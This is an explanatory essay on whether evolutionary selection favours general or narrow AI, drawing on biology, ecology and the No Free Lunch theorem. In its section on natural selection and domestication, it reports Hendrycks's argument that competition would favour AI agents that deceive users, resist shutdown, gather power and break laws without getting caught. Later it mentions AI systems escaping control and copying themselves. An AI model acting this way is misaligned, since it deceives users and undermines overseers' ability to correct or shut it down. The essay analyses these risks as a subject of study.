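# Does selection favour general, human-level AI or narrow AI?

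## What does it mean to say that a trait of an AI system is selected?

People copy AI systems, alter them, keep some and drop others. A trait is selected if it makes the systems that have it spread more. The question here is whether general ability at about the human level is such a trait, or whether systems good at a few tasks spread better.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich trace the comparison between machines and evolving creatures to 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. That year, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. Boudry and Friederich point out that many such forecasts mistook evolution for progress towards greater complexity and intelligence, with machines as the next stage. Natural selection has no such direction. Whether it favours broad ability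 depends on what leaves more copies in a given setting. This needs working out for AI, because it isn't obvious what counts as a copy or who does the selecting.

A current AI model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, which a developer sets by training on data. A base model is trained on broad data, and people make other models, called derivative models, from it. They may fine-tune it (train it further on data for a particular use), distil it (train a smaller model to reproduce its outputs), merge it with another model, or compress it so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A model and its derivatives and successors form a lineage. The model's fitness is the expected rate at which it leaves copies, derivatives and successors, by some stated measure.

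### Lewontin's conditions

The standard test of whether natural selection operates in a population comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions, in a passage that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
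- Differing reproduction: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, so that fitness itself runs in families.

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet. They don't require a particular mechanism of inheritance, which might be genetic or cultural, or a particular reason why some variants reproduce faster. Resources don't have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other.

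The losers don't have to die out, either. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, illustrates this with a simulation in which each blue ball adds two copies of itself per generation, each red ball adds one, and no ball dies. By the sixth generation a single blue ball has become 243 and a single red ball 32, so the reds have grown in number while falling from half the population to under 12 per cent. Narrow AI systems could likewise grow in number every year and still make up a shrinking share of all AI systems because general ones grow faster, or the other way round.

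AI models vary. Boudry (2025) lists GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini as rival variants in *The Selfish Machine*, a short essay version of his paper with Friederich. Models also reproduce at different rates, since some attract many buyers and companies withdraw others. Inheritance is less straightforward. A fine-tuned derivative starts from its parent's parameters and so resembles it closely, but a successor trained from scratch may share no parameters with its predecessor. The machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that inheritance still occurs, because developers reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

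That is enough to make generations resemble each other, which is all Hendrycks requires. Lewontin's stricter wording also requires success to carry over from one generation to the next. A developer could repeat a popular model's recipe and get a very similar model that nobody wants, perhaps because rivals have since improved theirs. The new model would then inherit the old one's traits but not its success.

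### What counts as a copy

Counting a dog's puppies is simple. With a model there are at least three things to count, and different people control them.

A company can run more instances of a model by loading the same file onto more processors. Inheritance is then perfect, and no new variation arises. Users and whoever pays for the computing drive this copying. Developers inside or outside the company can also make derivatives, choosing the parent and introducing changes deliberately. Or the laboratory that built the model can train a successor by the same recipe, with similar architecture and data and often at a larger scale. Managers and investors make that decision, and they copy a method more than a model.

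One model can rank very differently on these counts. A large model that a company offers only through its own website may have millions of users, which puts it near the top by instances. But it will have few derivatives, because outsiders can't get the file. A small model that anyone may download can have thousands of fine-tuned versions that hardly anyone runs. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, has almost no instances or derivatives because DeepMind never released the trained network. Its recipe still spread when volunteers followed the published method to build the chess engine Leela Chess Zero.

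The choice of what to count can even reverse the answer. If developers turn a general base model into hundreds of narrow tools, selection favours breadth when we count the models that developers build on, but not when we count the models that result. Lewontin describes a similar conflict in the mould *Aspergillus*, where a mutant particle spreads inside the cell by suppressing the normal version, yet kills any mould that carries only the mutant. Selection favours the mutant among particles and acts against it among moulds.

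### Selection of and selection for

A trait can spread without causing any of the spreading. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober used a toy, which Luque describes, to distinguish such traits from those that do cause it. Balls of various sizes and colours sit on the top platform, and the holes in each platform are narrower than those in the one above. When someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level, and these happen to be the green ones. There is selection of green balls, but selection for smallness, because their size let them fall through and their colour made no difference.

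*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) repeats the formal definition that there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes greater reproductive success in that population. Selection of a trait requires only that individuals with it have higher average fitness than individuals without it. Sober's example is the heart, which pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Every animal with one of these traits has the other. To find out which trait was selected for, one would stop the pumping but keep the noise, then muffle the noise but keep the pumping, and see which change hurts survival. Geneticists run a similar test when they knock out two linked genes one at a time.

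The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that a mindless process can't distinguish two traits that always occur together. Sober replied that the cause of the success is a fact about the world, whether or not any mind identifies it, and that experiments can uncover it.

Breadth, the range of different tasks a system can do, might be like the heart's pumping, which was selected for, or like its thumping, which is a by-product. Perhaps buyers want one system for everything, and so select for breadth. But perhaps they mostly want good computer code, and the cheapest known way to get a good coder is to train a model on so much varied text that it can also discuss medieval trade. Breadth would then spread just as fast, but as a by-product. To tell which is true, we could apply the same test as for the heart. We could offer buyers a system with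 the same coding skill, price and speed that can do nothing else, then one that keeps the range but codes worse, and see whether they leave in each case. The result matters because a by-product lasts only until someone finds a cheaper way to make what buyers are paying for.

The phrase "selection favours general AI" is also incomplete because it doesn't specify an environment. Sober (2008) makes this point about a similar comparison in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*. Fodor had argued that there is no truth about whether being big is fitter than being small, since the world is full of creatures of both kinds. Sober replies that there is a truth once the environment is specified. His example is the biologist Ronald Fisher's model of sex ratios. In a randomly mating population where sons and daughters take equal resources to rear, a surplus of males creates selection for producing daughters.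 The relevant environment there is the population's own make-up. Similarly, a specialist system might have an advantage in a market crowded with general assistants.

Lewontin reports an experiment in which a mutant's advantage depended entirely on its environment. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues grew RNA molecules in a test tube with a chemical that slows their replication. The original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes.

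### General, narrow and human level

A general system here means one AI system that performs, or quickly learns, many kinds of task with no common objective. A narrow system is one that developers built or tuned for one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. Human level means matching a capable adult across most cognitive tasks, which requires both breadth and performance, and a system can have one without the other.

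IBM's Deep Blue performed well but lacked breadth, since it could play only chess. It defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching over 200 million moves per second, according to Hendrycks. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 had breadth, since it attempted translation, summaries and question answering with a single set of parameters, but it did them far worse than a competent adult. Hendrycks calls AlphaZero a general game-learning algorithm, which is fair compared with Deep Blue, but AlphaZero is still narrow by the definition above because every game it learns has the same objective of winning under fixed rules.

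Someone who claims that selection favours human-level AI might therefore mean that it favours range, skill, or some combination of the two close to that of humans. Evidence for one of these claims does not by itself support the others.

### Natural selection or domestication?

Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and armed forces amounts to natural selection on AIs. Each adopts whichever AI agents work best, because those who hold back lose to rivals. Over time, they delegate more tasks to the agents and check their work less. For example, a firm that has spent a year getting good advertisements from its system by giving it detailed instructions will start simply telling it to devise the next campaign. People still choose at every step, but Hendrycks thinks competition largely determines what they choose, so he sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection.

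He concludes that selection will tend to favour selfish agents. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better and spread. Deceiving users, resisting shutdown and gathering power could give agents similar advantages. Hendrycks and co-authors restated the argument later that year in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023).

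Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, with no motive implied. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasitic flatworm that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. If a flatworm can be selfish in this sense, a narrow program for keeping people looking at a screen can be too, so none of this is yet an argument about general ability.

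Hendrycks's paper gives reasons to expect selection for both general and narrow AI. When people delegate open-ended tasks, systems that can handle whatever comes up have an advantage. His history of the field also runs from Deep Blue, which was transparent but could only play chess, to deep learning, which gave up transparency for versatility and performance. (This history doesn't show that versatility itself was selected, because performance could also explain the shift, as AlphaZero could have beaten Deep Blue at chess.) But Hendrycks also expects people to fine-tune a generic model for their own needs, and he compares specialised agents to an army of warriors, nurses and technicians, which outperforms an army of warriors alone. That would fit a world of general base models with specialised derivatives.

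Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that this settles very little. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which populations are nearer to or further from the textbook case of natural selection along several dimensions: how faithfully individuals replicate, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features. AI development is quite far from the textbook case. Developers make large jumps between versions, whereas changes in nature are mostly small and random. Developers also borrow freely from rivals, which mixes the lines of descent. Above all, they decide with some foresight which systems to keep.

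Boudry and Friederich say domestication is a better comparison. Biologists usually define it by control of reproduction, so house cats qualify only partly, because most choose their own mates. Dogs qualify fully, and breeders have made many of them meek by not breeding from those that bite. Similarly, GPT-5 exists because people decided to build it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted its rivals and reproduced. On this view, Hendrycks establishes natural selection in a minimal sense that also covers dog breeding, but then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality just as some breeders have bred dogs to fight.

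The charge that the meaning has shifted seems right, but whether it answers the worry depends on how much freedom the breeders have. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer in competitive industries, but passengers notice crashes and regulators know what a reactor failure looks like. They grant that AI has far more uses and is much more opaque, which may make it harder to regulate, but they don't think either fact makes selection blind.

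The theoretical case that blind selection produces selfishness rests on the fact that an instinct for self-preservation raises fitness in almost all circumstances, whereas most species survive without general ability. Under domestication, general ability spreads if breeders want it or if it comes with something they want, so the relevant evidence is what they copy and pay for. Boudry and Friederich expect breeders to have strong incentives to build systems with situational awareness, meaning a grasp of what they are and how they affect the world, because such systems would be more powerful. Hendrycks thinks breeders' wishes matter less, since a firm that prefers a few well-understood narrow tools may have to give them up if a rival's general agent does the work for less. Both sides could therefore agree that general systems are replacing narrow ones but disagree about whether anyone is free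 to choose otherwise.

Both camps argue in words rather than formal models. The economist Tyler Cowen objected to this in April 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution. Evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models, and he wanted to see one before anyone drew extreme conclusions from Hendrycks's paper. He asked that the model assume that people reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they already did in preferring GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and that people can set terms for AIs much as employers do for staff.

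Hendrycks does appeal to one piece of mathematics, the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its standard form it reads:

w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

Here z is the value of the trait in a parent, w is the number of descendants the parent leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more descendants. The last term accounts for how descendants differ from their parents.

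An invented example shows why that last term matters for AI. Two general models (z = 1) leave three descendants each, and two narrow ones (z = 0) leave one each. The average w is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so if descendants have the same z as their parents, the share of general systems rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from a half to three quarters. If developers instead fine-tune one in three descendants of the general models into a narrow system, the last term becomes −0.5 and cancels the covariance. General models still leave three times as many descendants each as narrow ones, but their share stays at a half.

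However, the equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any population. It doesn't determine whether the covariance between a system's breadth and its number of copies is positive or negative, and it doesn't distinguish "selection for" from "selection of". Cowen wanted something closer to Fisher's model of sex ratios, in which stated assumptions yield a definite prediction about what will spread.

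### Breeders and ecosystems

People still do the copying in all of this, even when competition leaves them little freedom. In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish this breeder scenario, in which people decide which AI systems to copy and by what criteria, from an ecosystem scenario, in which AI systems copy themselves and no person sets the criteria of success. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry compares this distinction to the one he and Friederich draw between domestication and blind evolution.

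The fit is close but imperfect. Boudry and Friederich also consider AI systems that escape human control and then plan their own successors. This is an ecosystem scenario by the definition just given, because no person would set the criteria, but the selection would not be blind. Breeding is also untested in one respect, since people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves, as the sceptics' site The NESS (2026) points out.

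When people choose which AI systems to copy, general ability can spread because people want it, even if it does nothing for the system that has it. Among systems that copy themselves, it spreads only if it helps a system get computing power, keep running and make more copies, or if it accompanies another trait that does. Both kinds of selection could act on the same lineage. Starting another instance takes a command and some rented processors, while training a large successor can take a data centre, so AI systems could begin to copy themselves as instances while people still decided which base models to train.

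## When did biological evolution favour general intelligence?

Living things are the only population that has evolved for long without anyone choosing which members reproduce, apart from some small self-copying programs in simulations. An organism's surroundings, including its rivals and predators, determine how many offspring inherit its genes. If general intelligence usually helped organisms leave more offspring, we would expect it to have evolved many times, as eyes did. As far as we know, intelligence that can build civilisations has evolved only once, and biologists and astronomers disagree about what this implies.

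### Mayr and Sagan

In 1995 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan argued about whether it was worth listening for radio signals from other planets (*A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, reprinted 1996). They agreed that planets and simple life are probably common, but disagreed about how often life becomes intelligent.

Mayr argues that selection rarely favours high intelligence, because it has evolved so rarely. Life began about 3.8 billion years ago, and for the first 2 billion years it consisted of bacteria and similar cells, in perhaps 50 to 100 lineages, none of which became intelligent. Neither did any of the millions of species of plants and fungi that came later. Animals split into 60 to 80 major groups, but high intelligence appeared only in the one that includes the vertebrates, and only in a single order of mammals. Mayr guesses that as many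 as 50 billion species have existed, of which only one founded a civilisation. By contrast, traits that selection favours, such as eyes, have evolved independently scores of times.

Mayr suggests two explanations for why high intelligence is rare. Selection may not favour it, since millions of species survive without it, or it may be extraordinarily difficult to acquire. Brains need a great deal of energy, and although the human line split from the chimpanzee line about 5 million years ago, it acquired its modern brain less than 300,000 years ago. He cites a suggestion that our ancestors first had to leave the trees completely, so that mothers had their arms free to carry babies who were helpless while their brains finished growing.

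The implications for AI depend heavily on which explanation is right. If high intelligence seldom increases fitness, AI systems that copy themselves might do without it too. If it does increase fitness but is hard to evolve, engineers might reach it by a route that was closed to apes. Mayr's count is consistent with both explanations, because high intelligence would be equally rare either way.

Sagan accepted that evolution has no foresight. But he thought that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and he saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. He also argued, against Mayr, that another planet would only have to produce some creature able to build a radio telescope, not anything like a human. There may be many routes to such a creature, and their combined probability could be substantial even if each was very unlikely.

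Sagan also disputed Mayr's count of one success in 50 billion. Some of the bacteria and single-celled organisms that Mayr lists as failures are our ancestors, so their descendants did become intelligent, and Earth has another 5 billion years left. Sagan argued that if we can extrapolate from Earth, we should conclude that a planet full of species produces a technological one well within the lifetime of its star, and that if we can't, Mayr's figure is worthless too.

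Mayr replied that if being smart were simply better, bacteria, plants and fungi should have evolved intelligence. This counts against the claim that smarter is always better, but not against the claim that smarter is better, other things being equal. Other things are never equal for a mushroom, which can't move and would have little use for a brain.

The two men also used different denominators. The same success is one in 50 billion if we count species, and one in one if we count known inhabited planets. Species are the better unit for asking whether a typical lineage gains by becoming more intelligent, but 50 billion species are nowhere near 50 billion independent trials, since they share ancestors and most of them live in ways that make little use of a large brain. The first species on a planet able to debate this question will also find no others that can, even if several would have evolved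 the ability later.

### The trouble with being the example

Another problem with Sagan's own inference is that it treats Earth as a planet picked at random, but we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) analyses how this affects the argument that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence because blind evolution did.

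They compare two hypotheses. On the first, simple nervous systems can improve smoothly until they reach the human level, and most planets with life get there. On the second, evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10^1000 planets with life gets there. On either hypothesis, everyone who asks how likely evolution is to produce human-level intelligence will find that it produced their own ancestors, so we can't work out the odds from our existence alone.

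Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. According to the self-indication assumption, your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers, which strongly favours the first hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to settling the question with almost no biological evidence. Anyone who rejects the assumption needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't bias, and the best candidates are animals that evolved intelligence in lineages other than ours.

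Shulman notes in a set of slides that octopuses, crows and elephants all share a flatworm-like ancestor with us, and that we would exist even if octopuses had never become clever. Getting from a flatworm to an octopus or a crow therefore seems fairly easy, and reaching the human level could be fairly easy too. But the last step, from crow or chimpanzee to human, might be the hard one, or the flatworm's nervous system might have been a rare piece of luck that happened to be easy to extend. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evolutionary record is still consistent with human-level intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, although it rules out many particular reasons why it might be.

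Crows and octopuses are therefore better evidence than humans of what selection favours. Flexible problem-solving evolved to a moderate level on several branches and went no further. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this might happen even where intelligence is useful, because a better brain can use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned.

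### What learning costs

*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons why most animals are only moderate learners. There may be no selection for better learning, there may be no useful genetic variation for selection to act on, or the costs may exceed the benefits. Breeding experiments can help distinguish between these explanations. If people can breed better learners within a few generations, the genetic variation already existed, and they can then check whether other traits got worse as a side effect.

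Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend their guppy experiment, the best known of this kind, in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. Measuring a guppy's brain means killing the fish, so they let pairs breed first, then dissected the parents and kept the young of those with the largest or smallest brains for their body length. They used three separate stocks, each with a large-brained and a small-brained line. After two generations the lines differed in relative brain size by about 9 per cent.

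The researchers then trained females to find food by telling apart signs with different numbers of symbols, and the large-brained females did better. But the large-brained fish also had smaller guts, by about 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and produced 19 per cent fewer offspring in their first brood. This fits the expensive-tissue hypothesis that brains and guts compete for the same limited energy. If every brood shrank that much, large-brained fish would need to survive to breeding age about 23 per cent more often to offset this (1 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 1.23). They have little chance to do so in a laboratory tank with regular meals and no predators.

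It is less certain how much the larger brains improved learning. Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, disputed that the result showed larger brains to be better at learning, and the 2013 paper is a reply to them. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, then found that large-brained males were faster at learning their way through a maze to a female. However, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a test in which 96 females from the seventh generation had to learn which of two options was rewarded, then relearn it each time the experimenters swapped them. The task tests something close to what people mean by flexibility. Brain size didn't predict how the fish went about it, although by the fifth generation the lines already differed by 15.4 per cent in relative brain size and 11.9 per cent in number of neurons.

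The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped propose the expensive-tissue hypothesis, said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies. Other species seem to compensate for large brains in other ways, and she wanted to see the experiment done in mammals such as mice.

Brain size is only a stand-in for ability, but other researchers have bred animals for learning directly. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) did so for 51 generations. Flies could lay their eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. A few hours later, the experimenters offered both jellies without quinine and raised the next generation from eggs laid on the one that had never been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter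 therefore left more descendants. The bitter flavour changed from one generation to the next, so an inborn preference for orange or pineapple could not replace learning.

In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) raised larvae from these learning lines on scarce food alongside larvae of another strain. They competed less well than larvae from control populations, even though they weren't using the skill at that stage of life. Crosses between populations ruled out inbreeding as the explanation. So having the ability seems to reduce fitness, whether or not the animal ever uses it.

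Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found the same sort of trade-off between learning and lifespan. Flies bred for learning lived about 15 per cent shorter lives than controls. Flies that other researchers had bred for long life were almost 40 per cent worse at learning when young, although the difference disappeared with age. The trade-off appeared whichever trait people bred for, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one set of flies.

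The trade-offs aren't the same in every case, though. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps that, within ten generations, became faster at learning an association. Their brains were no larger than those of control wasps, and measurements of lifespan, fat reserves, body size and eggs showed only modest trade-offs. This may be because the wasps had become faster at one kind of learning rather than more general.

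The benefits can also disappear. Zimmer (2014) reported in the New York Times on an experiment in which Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki forced fruit flies into monogamy. Males normally fight off rivals and search for receptive females. After a few dozen generations without this competition, the flies had become worse at learning, which suggests that competition for mates had been maintaining their learning ability. Animals seem to evolve roughly as much of this ability as is worth having in their circumstances, which vary widely.

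### Birds in new places

The benefits are clearest when animals face conditions that their ancestors never met. In 2005, Daniel Sol and colleagues studied more than 600 cases in which people had introduced birds outside their native range. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. The advantage seemed to come from inventiveness, since the successful species also tended to be those that ornithologists had seen trying new foods or new ways of getting food.

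In 2017, Trevor Fristoe and colleagues tested whether changing environments select for large brains in birds. They found that birds with larger brains have steadier populations when conditions vary, but that in many lineages the large brain evolved before the move into variable habitats. Large brains helped those birds to spread, but something else must have selected for them originally.

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, give a general account of how this can happen. Cognition evolved mostly in small steps, but they identify five changes in how information flows through nervous systems. A hydra has a net of nerves with no centre. A flatworm has a brain that passes signals from senses to muscles, mostly in one direction. Insect brains add loops that can keep a signal active, so the insect can connect events separated in time. Vertebrates and cephalopods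 have many such loops running in parallel, and humans can also rearrange the flow to suit the task.

Each change made new abilities possible, but those abilities can't explain why the change evolved, because natural selection can't favour a trait for its future benefits. Barron and colleagues argue that ordinary selection for efficiency or robustness produced the new wiring, which later turned out to have other uses. In Sober's terms from the previous section, there was selection of the capacity for broader intelligence, but selection for something more mundane, like coordinating a larger body.

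### Generalists and specialists

Ecologists have a more developed theory of generalists, although it concerns diets and habitats more than brains. A cockroach counts as a generalist without being intelligent. The theory starts from the idea that an animal able to live in two habitats will usually do worse in each than an animal specialised for one. Without this trade-off, the generalist would outcompete the specialist. Douglas Futuyma and Gabriel Moreno reviewed the evidence for the trade-off in 1988 and found it patchy.

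Where there is a trade-off between doing well in one habitat and doing well in another, its shape affects whether selection favours generalists or specialists. In *Evolution in Changing Environments* (1968), the ecologist Richard Levins drew a graph with fitness in habitat A on one axis and fitness in habitat B on the other, and plotted every form available to the species. If the outer edge of these points bulges outwards, an intermediate form does nearly as well in each habitat as that habitat's specialist, and selection favours the generalist. If the edge caves inwards, the intermediate form does poorly in both, and selection favours specialists or a mixture of them.

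How the environment changes matters as much. Suppose (with invented numbers) that conditions switch at random between A and B from one generation to the next, for everyone at once. A specialist population multiplies by 1.5 in an A generation and by 0.4 in a B generation. A generalist population multiplies by 0.95 in both. If A and B are equally common, the specialist's ordinary average is also 0.95, so the two populations seem to do equally well.

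It isn't one, because populations multiply. Over one A generation and one B generation, the specialists multiply by 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the generalists by 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. Starting from 1,000 of each, after five generations of A and five of B in any order there would be about 78 specialists and 599 generalists. Long-run growth follows the geometric mean, which is dragged down heavily by bad generations. If A occurs a fraction p of the time, the specialists win only when

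1.5^p × 0.4^(1−p) > 0.95

which works out at p > 0.654. So the specialist needs its preferred habitat to turn up more than about 65 per cent of the time. (Both populations are shrinking at that point, and the specialists don't actually grow until p passes 69 per cent.) The threshold also depends on the price of breadth. If the generalist managed only 0.85, it would drop to about 57 per cent.

All of this assumes that a bad generation hits every specialist at once. If A and B were instead patches of ground, and offspring landed on them at random, some specialists would do well every generation. The ordinary average would then be the right measure of growth, and the specialist would beat the generalist if A covered only a little more than half the ground. If the specialist could also find its way to A and stay there, it would multiply by 1.5 every generation and outcompete the generalist.

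### Hedging without generalists

A lineage can also protect itself against change by producing a mix of specialists, which biologists call bet hedging. A second specialist in the example might multiply by 0.4 in A and 1.5 in B. A lineage that always produces half of each kind then multiplies by 0.95 in every generation, exactly like the generalist. If A occurs 60 per cent of the time, the lineage can do better by making about two thirds of its young A-specialists, which gives a geometric mean of about 0.97. This works only if parents keep producing both kinds. If each kind produced only its own kind, the two would be separate lineages, and each would multiply by 0.4 whenever the environment didn't suit it.

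Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, study an extreme case of this, which supplies some of the formal modelling that Cowen found missing from the debate about AI. In their model each individual picks one of two actions. One action succeeds with probability p and the other succeeds the rest of the time. Whoever picks correctly has m offspring and whoever picks wrongly has none. If a fraction f of the lineage picks the first action, the expected logarithm of its growth per generation is

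log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. If the first action succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the lineage does best when 60 per cent of its members choose it, even though each member would have better odds by always choosing it. If every member did so, the lineage would die out the first time the action failed.

So an unpredictable environment selects for variety in the lineage. Whether it selects for breadth in the individual depends on whether a generalist can do well enough despite not specializing, and in this model none can.

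Lo and Zhao go on to ask how quickly a population adjusts after a lasting change. In their simulations p moves from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions. They measure how long it takes for the loss of growth to fall to 1 per cent of its starting value:

| How the population adapts | Generations needed |
|---|---|
| Selection among fixed inherited behaviours | about 145 |
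| Selection, plus learning that offspring inherit (closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation) | about 22 |
| The same, plus trying out one random improvement each generation before learning | about 6.2 |

If conditions changed again every fifty generations, the first population would still be badly adapted to the last change when the next one arrived. This is perhaps the best theoretical reason to expect selection for the ability to learn. But Lo and Zhao's learners always move towards the right behaviour and have no fewer offspring because they can learn, whereas Mery and Kawecki's flies did have fewer. If Lo and Zhao had included such a loss, selection would favour learning only if conditions changed often enough.

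### Which premises carry over to AI

Extra abilities use up resources in AI systems as they do in animals, but the resources are computing time and electricity instead of food. Whoever pays for these can ask whether an extra ability is worth the money. The experiments don't show whether a broader AI system must be worse at its best task. The answer seemed to vary even between flies and wasps, so people who use ecological theory to argue for specialised AI need evidence from machine learning on this point.

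Narrow AI also faces changing demands. A program built around one country's tax rules loses its users when the rules change. But in the worked example, the specialist loses because it is stuck in habitat B and because the dead leave no offspring. Neither has to be true of AI, since people can keep two narrow systems and send each job to the right one, and a model that nobody runs this year is still intact on a disk. The geometric mean is a better guide to the companies that make these systems, because one bad year can permanently bankrupt a firm with a single narrow product.

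How quickly people can make a new specialist also matters. If developers can fine-tune a model in days while demands shift over months, a lineage of narrow systems can keep up with little loss. A general base model that people keep adapting into different narrow models closely resembles the lineage that hedges its bets by producing both kinds of young.

In one version of Lo and Zhao's model, variants are kept according to their scores on a faulty test. More searching then leads the agents to the wrong behaviour faster, even as their scores keep improving. Developers who keep whichever model does best on a very varied set of tests could similarly select for more breadth than any user needs, until the market corrected them.

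Evolution's need for gradual steps doesn't apply to AI. Each stage on the way to the human brain had to be good enough to survive at the time, whereas investors can fund an AI system that loses money for years. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers can also skip much of what evolution had to do. They can run their machines on electricity without first inventing the chemistry by which cells get energy, and they can set a smooth series of increasingly hard intelligence tests, which natural environments never provided. This greatly weakens Mayr's second explanation, that high intelligence is hard to acquire, but doesn't affect his first, that selection seldom favours it.

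AI also doesn't need gestation or childhood. Every human has to grow a brain and then spend years learning, and loses both the brain and the learning at death. Developers train a model once, and each new copy starts with everything the original learned. An instance that runs for ten seconds can use all its training, so the argument that learning isn't worthwhile in a short life fails for AI.

A guppy can use only its own brain, but thousands of small programs can send their hard problems to the same large model and do without it the rest of the time. This spreads the cost of training the model over all of them. It doesn't spread the running cost in the same way, because every request takes computing power, so a smaller system that does the same job with less computing power can still be cheaper.

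## Does concentrating on one task make a better AI system?

Biology does not settle whether an AI system must lose some skill at its best task to become broader. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that it must in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Their co-author Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks.

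In what amounts to a breeder scenario, buyers select which finished models spread. They neglect models that cost too much or aren't accurate enough at the jobs that matter, and keep the ones that suit those jobs better. If concentrating on one job makes a model better at it, models built for one job should spread.

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace general intelligence as its goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this if it can learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. They refuse to call such a system general, but it would be general by the definition used here, so they object to a single finished model meant to do everything, not to general learners. They expect adaptable systems to consist of many different modules.

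### Finite resources

Their simplest argument is that if a developer spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero, so a developer who concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those.

That is true, but nobody is trying to build a system for infinitely many tasks. With a finite number, the argument needs two further assumptions. One is that the tasks have nothing in common, so work on one doesn't help with the others. But a model that learns to read English to work on contracts doesn't have to learn it again for medical notes. The other assumption is that the narrow and the general system get equal budgets. Many kinds of customer can share the cost of training a general model, though, so its developer can often spend far more.

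Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to trade-offs between ecological niches, but for these they cite Futuyma and Moreno, who found the evidence patchy.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

The argument's mathematical support is the No Free Lunch theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues summarise as the rule that no single algorithm works best for every problem. In the version that David Wolpert proved in 1996, a learner sees some examples with yes-or-no labels and has to predict the labels of the rest. Every learner gets exactly 50 per cent of the unseen examples right on average when all possible labellings are equally likely.

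Suppose a spam filter has seen a hundred emails, and every one that mentioned a prize was spam. Three new emails arrive, all mentioning prizes. A sensible filter predicts that all three are spam. A perverse filter predicts that none are. The three emails can be labelled in eight ways:

| Emails that are really spam | Ways this can happen | Sensible filter's correct answers, each way | Perverse filter's correct answers, each way |
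|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Over the eight labellings, each filter makes 24 predictions and gets 12 right. Any other set of guesses would also get 12 right, because each email is spam in exactly four of the eight labellings.

The theorem doesn't favour specialists. A filter built only for spam also averages 50 per cent, because the average includes all the worlds in which past spam is no guide to future spam. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that, under the theorem, a learner does better than chance only if its assumptions fit the problems it meets. But a single assumption can fit a great many problems, such as the assumption that things that looked alike before will probably behave alike again.

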